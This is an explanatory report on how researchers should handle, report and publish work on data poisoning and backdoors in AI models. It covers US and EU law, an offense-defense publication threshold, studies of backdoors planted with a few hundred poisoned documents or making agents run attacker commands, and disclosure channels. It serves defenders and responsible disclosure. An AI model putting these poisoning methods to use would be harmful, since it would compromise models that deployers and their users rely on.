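*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers, for example by requiring them to publish safety plans and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

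Disclose.io is concerned about researchers who use AI as a tool. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing an attacker from someone with permission to test. The bill applies only to risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary security study approaches. Disclose.io still expects developers to respond by blocking requests that look like hacking, whatever their scale. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused such requests before legislators drafted the bills.

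Backdoor researchers would most likely be affected when a commercial coding assistant refuses to help with an experiment, and they could often use an open model instead. Connecticut's law reduces this problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, so an authorised test does not count. Developers may still refuse to help with such a test.

### What makers must report in the European Union

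Three EU laws could require a report after a backdoor attack. They apply to different organisations, and one incident could require reports under more than one of them.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadlines | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, then a final report | National incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
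| NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | An incident that causes, or could cause, serious disruption or considerable damage | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National incident-response team or regulator |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market regulator in the country where it happened |

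The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the full product requirements apply from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers file once, through a single online platform. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts, but can delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons.

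In ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. For example, if researchers show that their own face-recognition door camera admits anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses, the maker does not have to report an exploited vulnerability. If a burglar then uses the glasses, the maker must report the exploitation within 24 hours of learning of it.

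The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer complaint or a media report can trigger the maker's reporting deadlines, and that the duty to report continues after the maker stops supporting the product. A researcher's email with evidence of real attacks could presumably trigger the deadlines too. The final report on a vulnerability suits backdoors less well because it is tied to a fix. A maker that cannot afford to retrain its model might not owe that report for a long time, although the first two reports would still be due.

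The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. The United States also has separate rules for them, under the Food and Drug Administration. A hospital may still have to report under NIS2 if a backdoored model seriously disrupts its services. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state puts it into national law and the details vary.

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with poisoning more directly. It requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. This would cover a backdoor in a downloaded base model. Because Article 15 sets a design requirement, a maker could breach it before anyone is harmed, while the duty to report under Article 73 begins only after a serious incident.

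The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A maker therefore needs to confirm which timetable applies to its system.

### What researchers must report

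None of the three laws requires an independent researcher to report a backdoor found in someone else's product, but a contract with the maker or the conditions of a grant, for example, can. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a team does not become a regulated provider by building a poisoned classifier for a paper. The team could lose that exemption if it put the classifier to practical use.

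Researchers may also report voluntarily. ENISA planned to open its platform to voluntary reports after 11 September 2026, letting anyone report a vulnerability, a threat or a near miss. This could help researchers when a product's maker ignores their report. But the form is for flaws in products, so it may not suit a new poisoning technique.

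## Judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Researchers have few legal duties to report, so they largely decide for themselves whether to publish a new poisoning technique. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out factors to weigh in judging whether disclosing a piece of research would increase or reduce its deliberate misuse. It leaves out the general benefits of open science, such as economic growth and faster discovery, so a study could do badly on this test and still be worth publishing.

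### What the balance depends on

Publication adds little risk if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. A criminal group with expert staff may already know how to poison a public dataset, but may be unable to reproduce a result that took a university months of computing. Researchers often also argue that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument and ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every team could justify publishing by saying that others were about to.

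Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, but others are useless without money, expertise or access that few people have. For example, a backdoor method that requires control of the training doesn't help someone who can only post web pages. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but could not have invented it. Releasing working code widens the zone, because less skilled attackers can then use the method.

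Research intended for defence can help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that writes fake news, partly to develop a detector for such articles. When they discarded the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could use it the same way. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises a similar concern about the filters that AI companies apply to training data, and suggests that a company might limit who knows how its filter works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still an open question how to steer such research so that it favours defenders.

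Defenders benefit from a publication only if they learn something new from it. A warning helps little if the misuse is obvious, but much more if a system has many possible weaknesses and nobody knows which ones attackers can exploit. To be useful, the warning must also lead more people to work on a defence.

A defence may not exist, however. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or could be removed by a superficial change. They also ask whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detecting it is enough to stop or deter it.

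Finally, spreading a defence takes money and effort, and how much depends on who has to apply the fix. A company that runs a website can fix it for every user at once, but if the weakness is in a door lock, each owner has to replace the lock. Backdoors can resemble either case. The host of a popular model can replace the file on its site, but not the copies people have already downloaded and adapted.

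### Why the software presumption is weaker for AI

Most of these factors favour disclosure for ordinary software, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Patches are often quick to write and easy to distribute, and they remove the flaw completely. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves.

AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that the delay was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against their misuse.

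Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to patch than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. People have good reason to recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software might detect the fake voice, but using it widely could mean monitoring calls and sometimes flagging real callers. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that the defenders are often large technology companies whose own AI researchers may discover the same thing without help. They tentatively concluded that publication would aid misuse more than protection in "a significant fraction of cases".

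Their main argument fits backdoors only partly, because the owner of a backdoored model can in principle retrain it without asking anyone to change their habits. Their example of the master-key lock is a better comparison. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the whole system. Retraining is similarly expensive, and every owner of an affected model has to pay for it, so the presumption in favor of disclosure is weaker for backdoor techniques than for software flaws.

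### The case against secrecy

The students' replication of GPT-2 showed that secrecy can fail, but a stronger argument against secrecy is that nobody can check a decision to withhold. Researchers who withhold a technique are guessing how likely attackers are to find it and how hard it would be to defend against. Outsiders who could correct those guesses do not know about them. Suppliers also have little reason to pay for a defence against an attack that their customers have never heard of. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves acknowledge that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account.

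Secrecy can protect people if those who keep the secret can also build the defence. A company that finds a weakness in its own training process can fix it before telling anyone. A university group with a general poisoning technique usually cannot, because it does not control the models at risk. Its silence protects people only as long as attackers don't discover the technique themselves.

This argument depends on publication leading to defences, which happens less reliably than its supporters suggest. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. In security conferences and journals, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90. One reason is that an attack needs to work only once, perhaps under favourable conditions, while peer reviewers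 expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it.

The figures are a weak objection to publishing attacks. Researchers have written 518 papers on defences, so they are clearly not ignoring them, and companies may use others that they don't disclose. Zhang does not want fewer attack papers. But the literature contains few defences that are ready to use, so a researcher who expects an attack paper to protect people should be able to say which defence it would lead to and who would install it.

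### A worked threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Let q0 be the chance that attackers use a technique within a year if it stays unpublished, and q1 the chance if the researchers publish it. Let f be the share of deployers who defend themselves after publication. Assume for now that the defence always works and that nobody adopts it unless the technique is published.

A deployer is exposed if attackers use the technique and the deployer has no defence. Without publication, every deployer is undefended, so the expected share exposed is q0. With publication, it is q1 × (1 − f). Publication lowers expected exposure when

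q1 × (1 − f) < q0, which is the same as f > 1 − q0/q1.

If attackers have a 30% chance of obtaining the technique without publication (q0 = 0.3) and a 90% chance with it (q1 = 0.9), publication lowers expected exposure only if more than two thirds of deployers defend themselves. If only half do, expected exposure rises from 30% to 45%. If attackers are likely to rediscover the technique, so that q0 is 0.6, the threshold falls to one third, and the same 50% response lowers expected exposure from 60% to 45%.

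| Situation | q0 | q1 | Share that must defend itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would almost never find the technique | 0.05 | 0.9 | More than 94% |
| Attackers might find it | 0.3 | 0.9 | More than 67% |
| Attackers would probably find it | 0.6 | 0.9 | More than 33% |
| Few attackers could use it even after reading the paper | 0.3 | 0.4 | More than 25% |

Relaxing the assumptions usually raises the threshold. In the second row, if 20% of deployers would have defended themselves anyway, the share defended after publication must exceed 73%. If instead the defence stops only 80% of attacks, 83% of deployers must adopt it. Timing also matters, because an attacker may act within a week of reading the paper, while a hospital may need months to replace a model.

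The formula also gives every deployer and attack the same weight. Large companies will probably defend themselves first, leaving the clinics with the least security expertise exposed. A backdoor in a diagnostic model can also do far more harm than one in a photo sorter. The formula counts one attacker the same as a hundred, so q1 may understate the effect of a paper that makes a rare attack common. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's own analysis, the formula leaves out the other benefits of publishing.

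Researchers also have to decide what to include in q0. It should include rediscovery by attackers, which AI tools probably make more likely. Publication by a rival team would also raise q0, but Shevlane and Dafoe's rule excludes it. That rule is a sensible norm for the field, but it can make q0 too low as a forecast. If a rival's paper is due next week, staying silent delays disclosure by only a week, and the researchers would do better to contact the other team and agree on a plan.

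Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula still helps identify what a disagreement is about. For example, two reviewers who disagree about publishing a paper may agree about the attackers and differ only on how many hospitals would respond.

### Souly and colleagues: 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that to poison a language model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data. Large models train on so much text that even a small percentage would be impractical to supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

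The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each configuration three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, so they could measure its effect without further training.

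The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which would require about 155,000 documents of the same average length for that model. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

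Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result might encourage attackers, but gave several reasons for publishing it. It considered poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It did not want defenders to be caught unaware by attacks they thought impossible. It also argued that the number of documents had never been the main obstacle for attackers, since one who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer, and that they struggle more to get any of their text into the training data.

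The UK AI Security Institute likewise said it wanted to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models. Souly and colleagues added in their ethics statement that the attacks were already in the literature, that they were releasing no code or data, and that they had not shown a backdoor surviving the later training that developers normally do.

The second reason is the strongest. The paper corrected a false sense of security among developers who believed that a larger training set made poisoning harder. Few organisations train large models from scratch, so a warning can reach most of those who need to act. Attackers were unlikely to train 72 models to learn how many poisoned documents they needed, but they could post a few hundred without knowing whether that was enough.

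The argument from the attacker's obstacles is less convincing, because the same announcement said that the low number made the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers". If the number matters that much, attackers learn something useful from the paper. The paper may also have encouraged some attackers. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed poisoned data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. Red Hot Cyber wrote that the idea was largely based on Anthropic's October research. The campaign is not a backdoor attack, because it supplies faulty code to make models worse in general. It was also unclear how many sites would join or whether companies could filter out the data. But the campaign suggests that a paper can raise q1 by convincing people that an attack is worth trying, even if they learn no new method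 from it.

Moving second helps defenders only if they can find the poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) described poisoned data that survived 11 defences applied to the dataset, and they recommended auditing the trained model as well.

About a year after the reassuring findings about later training, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, that a backdoor had survived it. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When the trigger was part of the user's own request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the attacker had to insert the trigger.

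This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. In a single run with 2,500, the inserted trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour, and that many documents may not be enough to make an agent run harmful commands reliably.

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering the training data will be enough, because a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. A deployer can do this without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, so f could rise even though no one can reliably remove backdoors. This defense and the small number of developers who need the warning together make a fairly strong case for publishing the 250-document result.

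### Clarke and colleagues: a check that can mislead

A company that acquires training data from outside might test each batch by training a model on it alone and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such a test can miss a backdoor. In their experiments, poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own produced a backdoor once the researchers added certain clean data.

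In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a small language model answer in German when a trigger was present. The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. With the trigger present, the share of answers that an AI grader judged misaligned, or contrary to human interests, rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. They also found the effect in a simple image classifier, but did not test large language models or training from scratch.

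Clarke and colleagues accepted in their ethics statement that an attacker could use the finding to design poison that is harder to detect. The experiments used small, freely available models, so a capable attacker could repeat them at little cost. Withholding the code would probably not have prevented this, because the team had Anthropic's model Claude reproduce all the results from the written descriptions.

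The finding is still valuable to defenders, who were unlikely to notice the problem themselves. Companies that rely on batch tests and people who estimate f would think they were protected, even though this kind of poison could get through.

Publication gives that company a reason to test the complete mixture of data, or the finished model. Such testing is difficult because the company would have to repeat it whenever the mixture changed, and it could still miss an unknown trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest combining the data only after removing features that reveal each example's source, but they have not tested this.

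They also point out that the effect can occur without an attacker. A developer might train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. The new model could show the trait only in the subject area of that specialised model, which a general safety test might not cover. The threshold formula counts only deliberate attacks, so it understates the benefit of publishing this result.

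## Whom to tell and what to report

Publishing a poisoning technique protects people only if enough of them respond. Researchers can make this more likely by first warning those best placed to act, but those people can be hard to reach. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security problems. Among companies that mainly sell data-science and machine-learning platforms, the share was 68%.

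Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI in their reporting policies. But among those that mentioned data poisoning, six accepted reports of it and one excluded them. A researcher should still report a backdoor to a company whose policy doesn't mention backdoors.

### Matching the recipient to the finding

| Who | What they can do about a backdoor | When to tell them first |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrain or withdraw the model and warn customers | The backdoor is in a model they trained |
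| Dataset maintainer | Remove poisoned entries and warn people who use the data | The poison is in their dataset, or the attack exploits how they collect or distribute it |
| Hosting platform | Remove or label a file and look for copies | The uploader is unknown or may be the attacker |
| Device maker | Assess the danger to users and update or recall the device | The model is inside a product the researchers tested |
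| Coordinator | Find and contact other organisations | Many organisations are involved, or the owner does not reply |

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product should normally tell its owner, but the apparent owner of a backdoored model may have planted the backdoor. Suppose a team finds a poisoned X-ray classifier on a model-sharing site. If the uploader is the attacker, a message could prompt them to delete the file and repost it under another name, so the team should contact the site instead. It should first save a copy and record the file's digital fingerprint, which the site can use to find identical copies. The fingerprint won't match versions that other people have adapted, so the team should also warn any developers it knows have built on the model. The team should include the trigger in these private reports but not in a public comment, because anyone who learns it can use the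 backdoor in copies that are still running.

For a technique, the team can work out which step of the attack somebody could block. If an attacker has to get text into a public dataset, the dataset's maintainers and the developers who train on it can act. If the weakness is in the software that converts models for particular hardware, its makers can act. If the attacker has to control the training, the customers who pay others to train their models need the warning, but there are far too many to contact individually, so the paper has to serve as the warning. The team should also tell the owner of any current model on which the attack worked, even if it picked that model only as an example.

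Researchers own any harmful artefact they make themselves, and they have nobody to notify as long as it stays in the laboratory. If it leaks, they should ask the site hosting it to take it down, and they should publish its fingerprint so that people who downloaded the file can recognise it. They should do both immediately, even if they don't yet know how it leaked.

### When many organisations are affected

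*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how a team told 28 providers of language models about the same weakness, a side channel that let an eavesdropper learn about private activity from indirect signals. Disclosing it raised the same problem as disclosing a backdoor, because the affected systems had many owners. The team sent technical descriptions in June 2025 and supplied demonstrations on request. By November, OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had introduced defences. Other providers declined to, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

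Contacting 28 companies is a lot of work for a university group. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) that researchers can extend an experiment to more models by adding computing power, but they still have to contact each organisation personally to disclose the results. When there are too many organisations for the team to contact, it makes sense to bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

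Someone must also decide whom to tell first. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described the response to critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while security companies including Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the public announcement. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since used the episode to develop a five-stage response plan, under which the maintainers decide who learns first.

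The maintainer of a poisoned dataset could do the same, because they may know who trains on it. A general technique has no maintainer, so the researchers have to choose whom to tell. They would do well to limit early notice to organisations that can act on it before publication, since every additional recipient could leak the details.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who formerly led the security team for the Go programming language, argues that keeping a vulnerability report confidential now gains defenders little because attackers can ask a language model to find the same flaws. Valsorda thinks the bottleneck is now working out which reported flaws are real.

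That argument applies fairly well to a poisoning technique that others could reinvent with AI tools, but less well to a backdoor in a particular model, which is hard to find without the trigger. In both cases, the recipient is probably short of time, so a report that is easy to check is more likely to get a response.

### When nobody owns the problem

Many people still use open models that the original developer no longer maintains. Lent and colleagues advise making a reasonable attempt to reach someone anyway, by emailing the researchers whose paper introduced the model or posting on the site that hosts it. Such posts are usually public, so the team should say in the first one only that it has a security problem to report and wants a private contact.

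If that fails, the team can go to a computer emergency response team, such as CERT/CC, or to a trusted group of specialists, and then decide whether to warn the public. Lent and colleagues note that users can replace most language models fairly easily. A public warning can therefore be useful even without a fix, if it identifies the model and version clearly enough for users to tell whether they have it.

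Replacement is much harder in medicine. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which an implanted device has a security flaw and its manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients about the flaw respects their right to make decisions about their own bodies, but it may frighten them about something nobody can repair. A sensible first step would be to consult clinicians who treat people with the device, since they may know of ways to reduce the risk.

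### What a usable report contains

Longpre and Appel propose a standard report on AI flaws. It would identify the system, say when the problem occurred, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list any policies it violates and include tags that help the recipient set priorities. A report on a backdoor needs some further details. A reasonably complete one would contain:

- a short statement of the problem, including whether the team found the backdoor or planted it in a test;
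- the exact model or dataset, with its version, source and digital fingerprint;
- the access an attacker would need, and the amount of poisoned data;
- the attack success rate and clean accuracy, with the number of trials behind each;
- steps to reproduce the result, and the trigger if the team knows it;
- the people at risk, and any evidence that someone has used the backdoor;
- anything the recipient can do now, even if there is no complete fix;
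- who else knows, whether anything is already public, and when the team plans to publish.

Longpre and Appel also want reports to include how often a model produces the bad output. For a backdoor, the team should measure this with and without the trigger. A classifier might give the attacker's answer on 47 of 50 scans with the trigger. This is weak evidence of a backdoor if it gives the same answer on 40 of the 50 without the trigger. The evidence is convincing if it never gives that answer without the trigger, although 50 trials can't rule out that it would do so up to about 6% of the time.

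Offering the poisoned model on request is better than attaching it to the first message, which a company may forward to many people or store in a system that outsiders can read. The team may also want to withhold some of its examples. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) allows the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, to withhold some of the inputs that cause a problem and use them later to check the repair. This would suit backdoors well, since a developer could train a model to handle the reported examples correctly without removing the backdoor.

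### One form for several recipients

A team may have to rewrite even a good report for each recipient. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that keep public databases. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and the longest, run by the research organisation MITRE, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, and nine offered a way to make a report public. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, though recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

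Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of a new form to report real flaws they had already found. People who send reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. Developers, for instance, needed to know which version of the model was involved and whether the reporter had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

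FLARE-AI, the resulting system, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It works in four steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one stops the submission and brings up directions to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
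2. The other answers determine which fields appear next. A working backdoor that has hurt nobody would presumably become a vulnerability report, and one that an attacker has used would become a security incident report.
3. The software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' systems can read. The reporter can download the file and stop there, in which case the server keeps no copy.
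4. If the reporter wants to send it, the software suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, such as its developer, a coordinator and an incident database. It then sends the report to those the reporter selects.

One option is to report through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. They can also issue CVE identifiers. A report about one model can therefore reach companies that the reporter didn't know were using it.

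The idea behind FLARE-AI is a few years old. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, called the reporting of AI harms ad hoc and looked to software security for a better approach. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre and Appel summarised, then proposed the standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data providers and developers. Longpre and Appel thought a central body was necessary because many products contain AI models without the public knowing, so no individual researcher could list all the companies that need a warning.

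FLARE-AI provides the standard report and the routing but not the central body. The lack of a central body has an advantage, since a large store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But unless a coordinator such as CERT/CC takes the case, the researcher still has to notice who hasn't answered and write to them again.

The system has a more serious gap for backdoors, because Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread when developers adapt a shared model or train on the same data, as many backdoors would. A researcher who uses the form should therefore consider separately whether to tell dataset maintainers and the developers of adapted models. Longpre and colleagues have so far tested only how well people can use FLARE-AI, so it is too early to say whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

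### Backdoor techniques that have no fix

Some companies exclude problems they cannot fix. Piao and colleagues found two whose policies gave this reason, including OpenAI, which said certain issues "cannot be fixed directly". Transluce makes a similar distinction from the researcher's perspective.

Under Transluce's policy, a reproducible problem is a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers can use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a problem before telling the public. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

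It classes most other problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or excessive flattery, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of them. The decision depends on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer would probably make it in the time available, and whether keeping the flaw private meanwhile would help or harm the public.

Under Transluce's policy, a backdoor in one named model will often count as a security vulnerability, because the developer can retrain the model or the host can replace it with a clean copy. A general attack technique without a fix meets the first two conditions for a vulnerability but fails the third, so, read literally, the policy places it with the behavioural flaws. It fits badly there because it is a method of attack, not something a particular model does. Transluce wrote the policy for flaws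 it finds while evaluating AI systems, and probably did not have general techniques in mind.

Under the case-by-case test, there are reasons both for and against waiting to publicize such a technique. If no fix is coming, there is less reason to wait for the developer. But publicity about a backdoor technique may help attackers, and unlike publicity about a model that flatters its users, it usually doesn't help customers choose a better product. Transluce makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody can patch the system. In some cases it may give developers more detail than it gives the public.

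Even when an attack has no fix, an organisation can often reduce the danger, for example by restricting who contributes to a dataset or having a person approve an AI agent's risky commands. If the team can identify organisations that would take such steps before publication, it should tell them first, as it would for a security vulnerability. If it can't, early notice only increases the number of people who know about the attack, and the remaining decision is how much detail to publish.

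### How often language-model researchers disclose

Researchers who attack language models rarely report having warned anyone. Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, all from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", but left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They then checked titles and, where necessary, abstracts for relevance. Sixty papers dated from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. They estimate that the sample covered roughly 35% of the relevant papers at the archive's main venues.

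Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure. In 36% of cases there was no working public code, because the authors had not released any or the link was broken or led to an empty page. Backdoor researchers were the most likely to mention that someone could misuse their work, so many of them had at least thought about the danger.

The complete absence of coordinated disclosure was probably less serious than it looks. Some researchers had attacked simple models they had trained themselves, which had no outside owner to warn. Many others used BERT and RoBERTa, older, well-studied models that are no longer state of the art, so a warning about one more attack on them might not have changed much. Lent and colleagues still consider these models candidates for disclosure, because Google and Meta distribute official versions and many people use them.

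The sample also included papers about defences, which may have had no new flaw to report. The survey could count only what authors wrote, so a team that warned a company but didn't mention it would have been counted as not disclosing. These explanations don't excuse everyone, because some papers involved newer models from companies such as OpenAI, which were easy to contact, and did not say whether anyone had done so.

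Lent and colleagues recommend that authors explain in the paper whom they told or, if coordinated disclosure was impossible, how they decided what to do. A few sentences would let later surveys distinguish teams that had nobody to warn from teams that never considered disclosure.

### Ten web-scale datasets

One disclosure about data poisoning led to changes within months. Most earlier research had assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

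Carlini and colleagues studied ten large image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with labels or captions. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list, and by then somebody else may control an address and supply a different image. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have poisoned 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. They also found that a malicious edit to Wikipedia could end up in the copies that developers use for training, even if volunteers soon removed it from the live site. Unlike the Minnesota team that sent faulty patches to Linux, they tested this without involving the volunteers. They analysed records of past edits and made none of their own, accepting that the results would be less accurate.

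Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed that each list include a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every original image, so that a user's software could discard any image that had changed. Six datasets adopted the proposal, two from the Conceptual Captions series and four from LAION.

Two of the other four datasets already had published hashes, but these had protected few people. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each of those two datasets could check the hashes. They therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used program for downloading the larger datasets, and posted backup hashes for datasets where they had data close to the original.

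The researchers succeeded partly because they had shown how a general technique could exploit specific weaknesses in named datasets. Each dataset had a maintainer who could act, the remedy required few resources, and the researchers did some of the work themselves. A team with a new poisoning method could do the same by working out how poisoned data would reach a real dataset and who controls that route.

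The hash check protects only people who turn it on, and it does nothing about poison that was already in place when the maintainer recorded the hashes. It also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes a picture. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of one dataset with what was online in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Anyone who enforced the check would have lost about two thirds of the dataset, which gives users a strong reason to leave it off.

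The Wikipedia disclosure had less reported effect. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a while and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues did not report any change in how Wikimedia makes the copies.

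## Setting the publication date

Researchers who privately warn a company or a dataset maintainer also have to say when they will publish. Without a date, the recipient can postpone the repair indefinitely, because users who do not know about the flaw cannot complain about it. If the date is too early, attackers can read about the flaw before users have a defence.

For ordinary software, the usual compromise has been 90 days. The custom comes largely from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software. It told vendors that it would publish after 90 days whether or not they had a patch, and many other researchers copied the rule. CERT/CC, however, normally waits 45 days.

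### Anthropic's new deadlines

Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other organisations' software, also allowed 90 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) announced shorter periods for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The last column of the table applies the new rules to an invented case, a critical flaw that Anthropic reports on 4 January 2027 and the maintainer patches on 24 January.

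| What Anthropic does | Old period | New period | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied | 30 days after the report | 15 days after the report | 19 January |
| Publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days after the report | 3 February |
| Publishes any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days after the report | Does not apply |
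| Publishes full technical details | 45 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch | 23 February |
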